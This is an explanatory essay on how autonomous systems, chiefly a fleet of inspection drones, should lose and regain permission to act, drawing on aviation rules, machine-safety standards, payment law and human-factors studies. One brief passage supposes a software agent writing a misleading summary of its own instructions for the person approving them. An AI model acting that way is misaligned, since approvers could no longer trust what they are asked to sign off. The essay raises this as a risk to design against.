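1. The drone begins a lost-link procedure that its operator programmed before the flight.
2. The controller sees the code and looks up the procedure in the drone's FAA certificate or authorisation.
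3. The controller coordinates other traffic so that the drone can carry out the procedure.
4. If the drone departs from the procedure, the controller treats the flight as a possible emergency.

In its conditions for such flights, the FAA has typically told operators to avoid unexpected turns and changes of height, and to leave time for the pilot to contact air traffic control. Small inspection drones generally fly under Part 107, a simpler set of rules that requires the pilot to check the control links before flight but doesn't prescribe a particular lost-link manoeuvre. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, so a company planning such flights needs to check which rules apply.

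The EU approves the fallback at two levels. Its product rules for several classes of drone require a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually also need an operational authorisation from a national authority. Under the risk assessment method of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the operator defines the space where the drone will work and a surrounding *contingency volume*, so the authority in effect approves space for both the work and the fallback. A drone that strays into the contingency volume must follow contingency procedures, which may bring it back or land it. If it leaves the contingency volume too, emergency procedures apply, which may include ending the flight immediately.

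Neither the American transponder code nor the European product requirement specifies whether a drone can resume its inspection when the link returns, so the operator's procedure has to cover this. The safest default is for the drone to continue its fallback until the pilot has checked the situation and approved something else, because a restored signal shows only that the two ends can communicate, and a crane may have gone up in the meantime.

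Other pilots also need to know what to expect. At a US workshop on drones, recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Marcie Langelier of the US Navy warned that people who fly in controlled airspace assume every aircraft in it is under continuous control, and that this assumption becomes dangerous when a large drone leaves that airspace and later returns. She also raised the problem of returning control to automated systems once normal operations have resumed. If a drone has been flying home for five minutes and abruptly turns back towards its corridor when its signal is restored, it surprises everyone who has planned around its flight home.

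### Whether a contingency plan is an authorisation

A drone that loses its link and then flies home or carries on inspecting is acting on instructions given before the link failed. People disagree about whether such instructions count as a valid authorisation or give the drone open-ended permission.

Supporters of contingency plans can point out that these plans already meet the definition of an authorisation. The approval may be better than one given during the emergency, because whoever gave it had time to study the map and ask questions. At the National Academies workshop, Rob Hughes of the aerospace company Northrop Grumman called flight planning critical for predictability and contingency planning. He also warned that a plan can run to several hundred pages and overwhelm the systems that process it.

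The objection is that a plan can cover only what somebody foresaw, and that the facts behind it go out of date while nobody can intervene. Bill Kaliardos of the FAA similarly doubted at the workshop that full automation was feasible in the foreseeable future, because people lack the experience to automate for unknown circumstances. If the objection is right, telling a system to continue when the link fails removes the protection that the lost-contact trigger was supposed to provide.

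Suppose the link to one inspection drone fails ten minutes into its 30-minute flight and stays down for an hour. Three plans would have very different results:

- **Return.** The drone hovers for three minutes, flies back for six and lands in one. It is on the ground ten minutes after losing the link and stays there for the remaining 50.
- **Continue until expiry.** The drone inspects pylons for another 20 minutes and then returns, landing 27 minutes after the link failed.
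- **Continue until the job is done.** The drone lands on an automatic charging dock when its battery runs low, then takes off again. When the link returns, it is still working on an approval that is 70 minutes old.

At the rate of change assumed earlier, there is a 9.5% chance that the facts will have changed by the end of the second plan's inspection. The operator accepted the same figure when approving a 30-minute flight, but the lost link still adds risk because the operator had expected to be able to withdraw permission. If a helicopter needs the airspace at minute 15, a drone with a working link can get out of the way, while one following the second plan flies on for another 15 minutes.

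Under the third plan, the chance that a drone's corridor has changed reaches 20.8% by the time the link returns. If one failed mast has cut off all eight drones and their corridors change independently, the chance that at least one approval is stale is 84.5%. Both figures keep rising during the outage, which may last as long as somebody is jamming the signal.

The critics are right about the third plan, because its permission ends only when the job does. The first plan is a valid authorisation for a limited set of actions. It still needs care, since its route may be obstructed or badly chosen, as the power-line accident in CHIRP's report suggests. The second plan, which resembles the railway option of not reacting to lost radio contact, is harder to judge. Continuing may be reasonable over empty moorland, but it is a poor choice where the ability to withdraw permission is one of the main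 safeguards, such as in airspace shared with helicopters.

A contingency plan should have an end that doesn't depend on the link to the operator, and time during an outage should count towards the original authorisation's time limit. Anyone who approves "continue" has also decided that the permission doesn't depend on contact with the operator, and should record why.

### A fallback table for the inspection drones

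A single failed mast could send all eight drones home together. Suppose they took off at the same time and are all at the far ends of their corridors, with 15 minutes of battery left. A drone returning alone would need 10 minutes, with three to hover, six to return and one to land. But if the base has only one landing pad, the last of the eight must also wait seven minutes for the others to land. It would then need 17 minutes, so its battery would run out before it could land.

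Leaving out the hover reduces the total to 14 minutes, but that uses four of the five minutes in reserve. The simplest remedy is to give each drone its own pad and its own return height. The table assumes that the company has done this and has also checked a return route clear of roads and wires, and emergency landing sites no more than two minutes' flight apart along each corridor.

| Lapse | Halt at once | Finish | Still permitted | Deadline and final state |
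|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry: the 30 minutes run out | Inspection, and any approach to another pylon | Backing away from the wires | Flying the approved return route | On its pad within 7 minutes |
| Revocation: a helicopter needs the airspace | Inspection and climbing | Backing away from the wires | Flying low to the nearest checked site, unless the operator directs otherwise | On the ground within 3 minutes |
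| Lost contact: the link drops | Inspection | Backing away from the wires, and leaving the air above any road | Hovering for up to 3 minutes, then returning | On its pad within 10 minutes |
| Failed condition: a repair crew enters the corridor | Inspection, and any movement towards the crew | Moving away from the crew and the wires | Hovering for up to 3 minutes while the operator decides, then returning | On its pad within 10 minutes, unless the operator reauthorises the flight |
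| Failed condition: the drone loses its satellite fix | Inspection and route-following | Using its cameras to move clear of wires, roads and people | A controlled descent | On the ground within 2 minutes |

If two lapses overlap, the drone follows the row with the earlier deadline. A drone that loses its link in the 29th minute therefore hovers for only one minute before its authorisation expires and it must return. If the link comes back during a hover, the drone keeps hovering until the operator approves the remaining work or the three minutes run out. If the link comes back during the return, the drone continues home unless the operator approves another action. After landing, it stays on the ground until somebody authorises a new flight.

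## Carrying out the re-approval

Suppose one of the inspection drones takes off at 10:00 with permission to inspect its corridor until 10:30. At 10:12 its camera detects a repair crew at pylon 5, which ends the permission. The drone backs away from the crew and the wires, then hovers. Pylons 7 and 8 still need inspecting, and the operator has three minutes to decide before the drone flies home. A full re-approval would go as follows:

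1. Confirm the fallback state. The operator checks the camera and the position display to make sure the drone really is hovering clear of people and wires. Without this step, the operator might spend two minutes considering a new permission while the drone drifts towards the crew.
2. Establish why authority lapsed. The alarm was for people in the corridor, and the picture shows three workers. If nobody looks for the cause, a cleared alarm can pass for a solved problem, when the workers have only stepped behind the pylon.
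3. Refresh the evidence. The operator takes a new picture of the remaining route and phones the crew's supervisor, who expects the crew to stay at pylon 5 until 11:00. An operator who relied on the pictures from before take-off would be making a new decision on old facts.
4. Present the proposed actions. The screen lists one pass at pylon 7, one at pylon 8, the route between them and an end time. With only a "Continue" button, the operator would have to guess whether the flight plan still included pylon 5.
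5. Identify an entitled approver. The company might let the operator approve flights over empty ground but require the crew's supervisor to agree when people are nearby. If nobody checks, the decision falls to whoever is at the console.
6. Record the decision. The log shows who decided, what they approved or refused, and on what evidence. Otherwise a colleague who takes over at 10:20 can't tell an approved flight from one that resumed by itself.
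7. Issue a new limited permission. It covers the two passes and ends at 10:24. Reviving the old permission would reopen the whole corridor until 10:30, including pylon 5.
8. Check the conditions again at the moment of action. Before setting off and before each pass, the drone checks that the way is clear, the link works and the permission is still in force. Without this check, it could fly into a crew that moved after the operator looked.
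9. Resume. The operator gives a separate start command and watches to see that the drone heads for pylon 7. If approval alone set the drone moving, the operator would have no chance to warn the crew first.

One well-designed screen can combine several of these steps, so that the operator reads the proposal, confirms it and creates the record in a few seconds. The check at the moment of action has to stay separate because it covers what happens after the approval. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) addresses the same gap between approval and action for software agents, whose decisions may take effect after the authority for them has lapsed.

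### Why resetting a machine does not start it

Factories have long experience with the last step. Suppose a worker opens the gate to a robot's fenced cell, which stops the robot, and goes in to free a jammed part. A colleague who doesn't know anyone is inside then closes the gate and presses the reset button. If the reset also restarted the robot, the robot could strike the worker.

Two international standards cover this situation. ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), deals with the parts of a control system that protect people. IEC 60204-1 deals with a machine's electrical equipment. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021) combines the 2016 edition of that standard with a later amendment, and a seventh edition is still in draft.

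Under ISO 13849-1, a manual reset is a deliberate action that must not itself cause movement. It only prepares the control system to accept a separate start command. According to PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, a supplier's guide, all the safety functions must be working before the reset can take effect. IEC 60204-1 applies the same principle to emergency stops. Under the older emergency stop standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a reset may only permit restarting, and someone must perform it where the stop was triggered. This probably helps because the person has to walk to the spot where someone saw danger.

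The reset button normally has to be outside the danger zone, with a good view of it. If part of the zone is out of sight from there, one solution is two buttons. A worker presses the first inside the zone, where they can check the part that was out of sight, and then has a limited time to leave and press the second.

According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the 2023 edition also clarifies that the control system must detect a change in the button's signal, to prevent foreseeable misuse. If a worker tapes the button down to save time, the signal stays constant and no reset occurs.

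A separate start command means two actions must go wrong before the robot moves unexpectedly. It also gives anyone inside time to shout, and separates two judgements that different people may be better placed to make. The person at the gate can confirm that the cell is empty, while the person running the production line knows which job the robot should do next. A train driver similarly restarts in two steps after a trip, first acknowledging the trip and later pressing the Start button.

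The separation between reset and start depends on how an engineer connects the parts. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* warns customers that they may need to add a start function after the reset to prevent an unintended restart, depending on their risk analysis and the path of the reset signal. If the motor is still receiving an old "run" command when the reset goes through, the machine may move at once. For the same reason, the drones should discard any commands left over from before the lapse.

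The 2023 edition also requires designers to specify the conditions for restarting and to limit remote access so that a machine can't endanger someone nobody has noticed. A drone operator many kilometres away has the same problem as a factory worker with a blocked view. The operator's nearest equivalent to standing outside the cell and looking in is a current picture of all the space the drone is about to enter.

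### Losing permission fast and regaining it slowly

A drone may lose its satellite fix, regain it for a second and lose it again. If its permission follows every change, the permission will switch on and off too. To address this problem in autonomous weapons, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy that a permission should contract as soon as the evidence for it fails, and recover slowly.

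Oktenli gives the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait over an area before attacking. Its data link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack, and then one clean position update arrives. If one good reading is enough to restore permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching interference on and off. He calls repeated switching of this kind "permission flapping".

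Under his proposal, designers would list the evidence needed for each kind of action, so that an attack could require more evidence than navigation. If a mandatory item failed, the permission would end immediately, but restoring the permission would require evidence that persists. The restored permission would be valid only for the evidence that supported it, including the sensor image, the software version and the navigation solution. Testers would try to defeat the recovery rule, for example with pulsed interference.

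Oktenli needs to define the link between permission and evidence more exactly. A camera may produce dozens of images a second, so if every new image voided the permission, the weapon could never use it. A workable rule would have to specify which changes void the permission, such as the target moving by more than a set distance.

Oktenli reports no trials of the proposal, and none appear to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from his earlier work on a small rover. His technical report *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026) describes 350 simulated runs with seven kinds of fault, and leaves tests on the physical rover to a later version. His funding proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, puts the rate of unsafe actions in simulation at 3.4% for his design and 42.3% for a simple on-off threshold. The design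 includes a gap between thresholds and a wait before authority rises.

He made the comparison himself, and it may favour his design. For the 75 physical runs he proposes, he defines an unsafe action as any command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level of authority. If he used the same definition in the simulations, the figures measure how well each design kept to those limits, not how often it would have hurt someone.

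### Two thresholds and a waiting time

Suppose each drone estimates the error in its own position and may make close passes only while that error is small. A simple rule uses a single threshold of 2.0 metres to end and restore that permission. A better rule ends it above 2.0 metres but restores it only below 1.2 metres, a gap that engineers call *hysteresis*. A stricter version also requires the error to stay below 1.2 metres for 20 seconds before permission returns.

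The drone takes a reading every five seconds. Starting at zero seconds, the estimated errors in metres are 1.0, 1.6, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0.

| Rule | Permission ends (seconds) | Permission returns (seconds) | Total time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 10, 20, 30 | 15, 25, 35 | 15 seconds |
| Two thresholds | 10 | 40 | 30 seconds |
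| Two thresholds and a 20-second wait | 10 | 75 | 65 seconds |

With the wait, the count begins at 40 seconds, but a reading of 1.3 metres at 50 seconds cancels it. A new count begins at 55 seconds and finishes at 75. The 1.3-metre reading makes no difference under the second rule, because the permission has already returned and the error is still below 2.0 metres.

The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the normal variation in the readings, or the permission will still switch on and off repeatedly. If the gap is too wide, the permission may hardly ever return. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which applies hysteresis to groups of software agents, cites a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse on systems that switch between modes. Such a system can become unstable if it switches too fast, even when every mode is stable by itself. Staying in each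 mode long enough, on average, prevents this if all the modes are stable by a common margin.

The waiting time also protects against lucky readings. Suppose the drone's position is still unreliable, but 30% of its readings look good by chance. A single reading would then wrongly restore the permission 30% of the time. The 20-second wait requires five good readings in a row. If the readings were independent, the chance that any given set of five would all look good is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. But an attacker who feeds the drone a false satellite signal can make its position look steady for much longer than 20 seconds. The designer needs a second source, such as a camera that recognises the pylon, to protect against deliberate deception.

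Although the wait makes it harder to trick a system into acting, it also makes it easier to stop the system from acting. If an attacker spoils one reading every 25 seconds, the drone never gets five good readings in a row and never regains its permission. Under the single threshold, the same attack would suspend the permission for only five seconds in every 25.

Oktenli considers a related objection, that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to create a safe area. He replies that leaving the permission unchanged would treat uncertainty as permission, and that a weapon can lose permission to attack while keeping permission to navigate, track or relay data. This makes jamming less disruptive, but the enemy still gets some protection from attack. He accepts that recovery rules should vary, since a long wait could be disastrous for a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack,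 for example. For an inspection drone, the worst result of a long wait is usually a wasted flight.

### When evidence can restore permission without a person

In the position error example, it isn't obvious why a person should be involved. The drone measures the error that caused the lapse, and the operator could do little more than read the same number on a screen. Approving every recovery would also take the operator's attention from the other seven drones.

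Some safety rules already allow automatic recovery. A manual for SICK robot equipment, copied on ManualsHive, requires manual reset and restart after an emergency stop. After a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a sensor can trigger, it allows automatic or manual restart. Automatic restart makes sense if the sensor covers everywhere a person might stand. If someone can walk past the sensor and remain near the robot, a clear signal doesn't show that the area is empty.

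Oktenli's position is slightly ambiguous. He would accept persistent evidence, independent corroboration, fresh operator input or some combination of them, but he warns against "automatic reauthorization". These views are consistent if a person has approved the recovery rule in advance, because the system is then using a conditional permission it already had. That advance approval is open to the same doubts as a contingency plan.

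One argument against automatic recovery is that a lapse is evidence of an underlying problem. A drone that has lost its position three times in ten minutes may be near a jammer, even if its last 20 seconds of readings are perfect. A person might wonder why it keeps happening, but a threshold rule treats the third recovery the same as the first. Automatic recovery can also hide a worsening fault, because the work still gets done and nobody has a reason to check.

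A drone's permission can reasonably recover automatically after a condition briefly fails if the drone can measure that condition directly, a mistake would do little harm, and the original time limit keeps running. The operator should see each recovery and be able to cancel it, and the rule should require a person's approval after, say, the second recovery in one flight. Permission that a person has revoked should not return automatically, because that person may know something that no sensor can detect. Evidence alone should not renew an expired permission either, because a time limit is meant to make somebody look again.

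### Tying an approval to what the screen showed

When a person does decide, the approval should cover only what that person saw. European payment law has a precise rule for this in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The rule applies to remote electronic payments, which carry a higher risk of fraud, and its name is *dynamic linking*. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the chapter that contains it, sets four requirements:

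- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the payment provider accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Suppose someone approves a payment of €250 to a plumber, and malicious software then replaces the plumber's account with a thief's. The approval code no longer matches the payment, so the bank must refuse it, even though the approval came from the right person.

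The drone company could apply the same method. When the operator approves the passes at pylons 7 and 8, the software calculates a short code from the pylons, the route, the minimum distance from the wires and the end time. The drone calculates the code again from the instructions it is about to follow, and moves only if the two codes match. If anyone adds pylon 5 or reduces the minimum distance, the drone needs a new approval. Each code should also work only once, so that the drone can't use one approval for a second set of passes.

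The designer still has to decide how to identify each item. The European Banking Authority notes that the payment rule doesn't specify how to identify the payee, which could be done by account number or something similar. For the drones, "pylon 7" is a risky identifier, because a map update could give that number to a different pylon without changing the text on the screen. Coordinates would avoid the problem, though the operator would also need to see the location on a map.

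Approving several actions together creates another difficulty. The EBA says the code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees. On that wording, it seems that somebody could swap the amounts owed to two payees without invalidating the code, because the total and the list of payees would stay the same. If the drone company approved "12 passes at these six pylons", the software could similarly move passes from a safe pylon to a dangerous one. It would be better to tie the code to each pass.

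A matching code also can't show that the approval screen was accurate. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, the founder of a technology company, recommends that the screen take its important details from the same structured description that the system will carry out. A software agent that writes its own summary for the approver could make worrying instructions sound harmless. Gervais notes that a draft web standard for payments considers a similar trick, in which a merchant gives one amount to the bank and another to the customer.

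### Who may approve

Who may renew a permission should depend partly on who gave or withdrew it. If an operator may authorise a 30-minute flight, the same operator can reasonably renew it on the same terms. But if an airspace controller ended the flight to make room for a helicopter, the operator shouldn't be able to restore it alone, because that would let the operator overrule the controller.

The operator who gave the original approval is the quickest and cheapest choice, and usually knows the flight best. But that operator may be reluctant to admit that the approval was a mistake, may want to finish the job before the end of the shift, or may have caused the lapse, for example by entering the wrong corridor.

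A second person can catch errors, but the benefit depends on what that person sees. If an operator and a second checker each miss one dangerous change in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of changes. But if half of each person's misses, or 5% of all changes, are invisible in the camera picture they both use, both will miss all of those. Each person also misses about 5.3% of the visible changes, so if those errors are independent, together they miss roughly another 0.3%, for a total of 5.3%. The second check then reduces missed changes from 10% to 5.3%, rather than to 1%. A phone call to the crew's supervisor, who can see the site, may help more than a second person checking the same screen.

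The second person's check also takes time. At one minute each, the fleet's 16 scheduled approvals an hour would take up 16 minutes of that person's hour, and an unexpected lapse leaves only three minutes before the drone must return. Two-person approval therefore suits infrequent, serious decisions. Each person should examine the evidence before learning the other's answer, and either should be able to refuse.

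A higher authority may know more about the wider situation and feel less pressure to finish the job, but it is usually slower and further from the scene. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 believed that the US Navy was trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and was already authorised to use them without Moscow's direct permission. Many accounts credit Vasili Arkhipov, another officer aboard, with persuading the captain not to fire. His objection was valuable even though he was in the same overheated submarine and had similarly limited information. Moscow had a wider view of the crisis, but a rule requiring its approval would have helped only if the crew had waited whenever they couldn't make contact.

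For the drones, the company could assign approval like this:

| Situation | Who may approve |
|---|---|
| The 30 minutes expire and a fresh check finds no change | The same operator |
| The link returns during the hover | The same operator, after checking the corridor |
| A repair crew is in the corridor | The operator and the crew's supervisor |
| An airspace controller has withdrawn permission | The operator, once the controller has released the airspace |
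| The same unexplained fault occurs twice | The company's safety manager, after the drone has landed |

The system also needs to establish that the right person made the decision. Gervais distinguishes between evidence that a biometric sample matches an employee, evidence that a living person took part, and evidence that this person approved the particular action. A face match at the operator's console might provide the first kind while the operator is looking at another drone. For a serious approval, the console should therefore require someone logged in under their own name to take a deliberate action next to the displayed details.

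If the person entitled to give re-approval doesn't answer in time, the drone should complete its fallback and land. Under a rule that passed the decision to whoever was available, or treated silence as consent, the approvals people find hardest to make would get the least scrutiny.

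## Giving the operator enough time and information to decide

If the operator doesn't answer within three minutes, the drone returns home and the company loses a flight. It is worse if the operator approves the request in time without being able to judge it, because the log then shows a valid approval. Researchers have measured how doctors, drivers of automated cars and people with insulin pumps respond to similar requests.

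### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

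Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
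| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, type of signal and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies.

Drivers given more time to take over respond later because they can check the mirrors and adjust their position first. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a short average take-over time shouldn't necessarily be a design target, and that a fast response may even be a sign of danger. They also warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe. The slowest responses cause the crashes, and the reported averages leave out drivers who never responded.

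Touching the controls is also different from understanding the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways. Some count the first physical sign, such as a hand on the wheel. Others count the first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint prefer the second definition, partly because some studies found that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations.

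Even the second definition doesn't measure understanding, since a driver can brake hard without having noticed the lorry behind. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* measures the time until the driver presses a "takeover" button. The equivalent for a drone operator would be the time taken to click "Approve", and an operator could click very quickly without ever looking at the corridor.

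Experiments that vary the amount of notice suggest that drivers take longer to understand a situation than to react to it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice, but most safely and with the least effort with seven. Another study found that drivers were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. These experiments differed in other ways, so the figures don't show exactly how long it takes to understand a scene. But a designer who considered only reaction speed would choose three seconds, which is less than the seven seconds drivers had when they reacted most safely.

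The average also doesn't show how slowly some drivers respond. In earlier work cited by *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver notice equal to a predicted take-over time plus a buffer. They add that too much notice can make things worse, because drivers become less alert or treat an early request as a false alarm. They don't quantify this effect, so a designer can't use it to decide how long the buffer should be.

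Some cars on sale may give drivers far too little time to touch the controls or understand the scene. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations their systems couldn't handle. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both figures are about a fifth of the average take-over time in the meta-analysis.

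A drone operator who only gives permission has to read a request and compare it with a picture, rather than take hold of a steering wheel, so the driving studies can't predict how long the decision takes. The company would have to time its own operators on realistic requests, including some they should refuse, and make the hover time long enough for the slower decisions.

### Alerts that doctors override

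Hospital software may warn a doctor that a drug they are prescribing interacts dangerously with something the patient already takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Approving a drone's flight for the twentieth time in a day is a similar task, as is answering a coding agent's approval prompts, because most requests are harmless and a few matter a great deal.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Assessors later judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are careless or the alerts are poor.

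*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the alerts. The study attributed false alarms to the software searching too long a period for interacting drugs and ignoring facts about the individual patient, such as measurements of heart rhythm.

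Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, or about one for every 40 overrides reviewed. A doctor who overrode every alert would rarely have reason to regret it, which is probably why the habit is hard to break.

The reasons that doctors enter can be just as hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 92% of them. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33%, and another 27% of the reasons were promises to adjust the dose as recommended. These doctors may have followed the advice after dismissing the alert, or they may have picked the quickest item on the menu. If the drone company added a box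 marked "corridor checked", a tick in its log would likewise not show whether the operator had checked the corridor.

None of these hospital studies varied the number of alerts to test whether doctors pay more attention when they get fewer. They show that people often dismiss repeated warnings, but the number of warnings may be only part of the cause.

### Insulin pumps that kept leaving automatic mode

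People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and both too much and too little can be dangerous. In September 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial "hybrid closed-loop" system. In its Auto Mode, the pump uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the background supply of insulin. The user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

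Auto Mode can continue only while the pump has reason to trust its readings and its own dosing. If that fails, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The pump detects a problem. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists five conditions: insulin delivery has been at its minimum for two and a half hours or at its maximum for four hours, the sensor may be reading too low, a blood test differs from the sensor by at least 35%, or no sensor data have arrived for more than five minutes.
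2. The pump switches to Safe Basal, a fallback state. For some of the conditions it also alerts the user to enter a blood glucose reading or calibrate the sensor.
3. If the problem is resolved, Auto Mode continues. According to Medtronic, the user doesn't have to do anything about intermittent signal interference.
4. If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump leaves Auto Mode and enters Manual Mode, in which it no longer adjusts the background insulin to the sensor readings.

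Some alarms skip the 90 minutes. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* gives high glucose and a blocked insulin supply as examples.

Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years*, followed 105 children for three months. Each child's pump left Auto Mode an average of 5.8 times a week, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. The sensor needed calibration two to four times a day (*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*).

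The automatic mode still seemed to help. The children used it for a median of 81% of the time, and their glucose was in the target range 65% of the time, up from 56% before. None had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, Medtronic staff were among its authors, and the children's parents had been instructed to help.

Ordinary users were less persistent. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started on the pump at a clinic. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 33% by 12 months. Of the 26 people who had stopped by 12 months, 16 cited sensor issues, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low blood sugar, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. The researchers describe alarms and sensor calibration as a major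 concern for patients.

Some people stop using diabetes devices, and alarms and workload are among the reasons. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children on hybrid closed-loop therapy. Their use of the automatic mode fell from 78% of the time at four weeks to 63% at six months, and ten children eventually gave up. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, seven of the 25 children who stopped using their glucose monitor blamed too many alarms. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* lists an unexpectedly high workload among the reasons that people abandon closed-loop systems.

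This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the requests, because "sensor issues" could include inaccurate readings as well as constant requests for calibration, and nobody randomly assigned users to receive more or fewer requests. But Medtronic's later systems reduced the demands on users, which gives a partial test.

The 780G can give correction doses automatically and lets the user choose a lower glucose target. diaTribe, a diabetes news organisation, reported that the pump's algorithm was designed to produce fewer alarms. In the 780G's main trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, the system left automatic mode 1.2 times per participant per week. Missed calibrations still caused about a quarter of those exits. A newer sensor then removed the need to calibrate. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports on its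 use by 176 trial participants and more than 36,000 other people.

| System and users | Exits from automatic mode, per person per week | Share of time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 670G, children aged 7 to 13 | 5.8 | 81% (median) |
| Later system, adolescents and adults | 1.2 | Over 94% |
| 780G with the calibration-free sensor, all ages studied | About 0.7 | Over 90% |

The rows cover different people, so the comparison probably overstates or understates the improvement. The FLAIR trial compared the 670G directly with the later system in 113 people aged 14 to 29. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the later system produced fewer alerts and kept glucose in the target range for longer, so the improvement doesn't come only from testing different age groups.

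It's less clear how many people now give up. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that users of the 780G and several rival systems spend a median of over 80% of their time in closed loop. These figures may leave out people who stopped using their system and no longer upload data.

Frequent requests can probably lead people to abandon a safety function altogether. Lal and colleagues found that people who used Auto Mode more had better glucose control, so those who turned it off to escape the alarms may have lost that benefit. A drone operator who is tired of false alarms might similarly turn off the camera's detector, or persuade the company to extend the 30-minute period to a whole shift. An extra request has a downside if it makes either response more likely, which the person writing the rule may overlook.

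### How long the drones wait for an answer

Suppose the drone operator needs an average of 45 seconds to judge each request. With 30-minute permissions, the eight drones make 16 requests an hour, which take 12 minutes, or 20% of the operator's time. With the 7.5-minute period considered earlier, they make 64 requests an hour, which take 48 minutes, or 80%. That leaves the operator 12 minutes for watching the drones and everything else.

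The wait grows much faster than the workload. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one person who handles requests in order, if they arrive at random and the decision times also vary randomly. When the operator is busy for a fraction *U* of the time, a new request finds an average of *U*/(1 − *U*) others already waiting or under review. If each decision takes an average of *S*, the mean wait before review begins is

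*W* = *S* × *U*/(1 − *U*).

At 20% this gives 45 × 0.25, or about 11 seconds. At 80% it gives 45 × 4, or three minutes.

The formula overstates the wait for only eight drones. It assumes an unlimited supply of requests and, at 80%, has more than eight of them in the system 13% of the time. In reality a drone that is already waiting can't make a second request. If each drone's next request comes an average of 30 or 7.5 minutes after its last approval, the results are much better:

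| | 30-minute permissions | 7.5-minute permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the operator's time, at 16 or 64 requests an hour | 20% | 80% |
| Mean wait in the simple queue | 11 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Mean wait with only eight drones | 9 seconds | 49 seconds |
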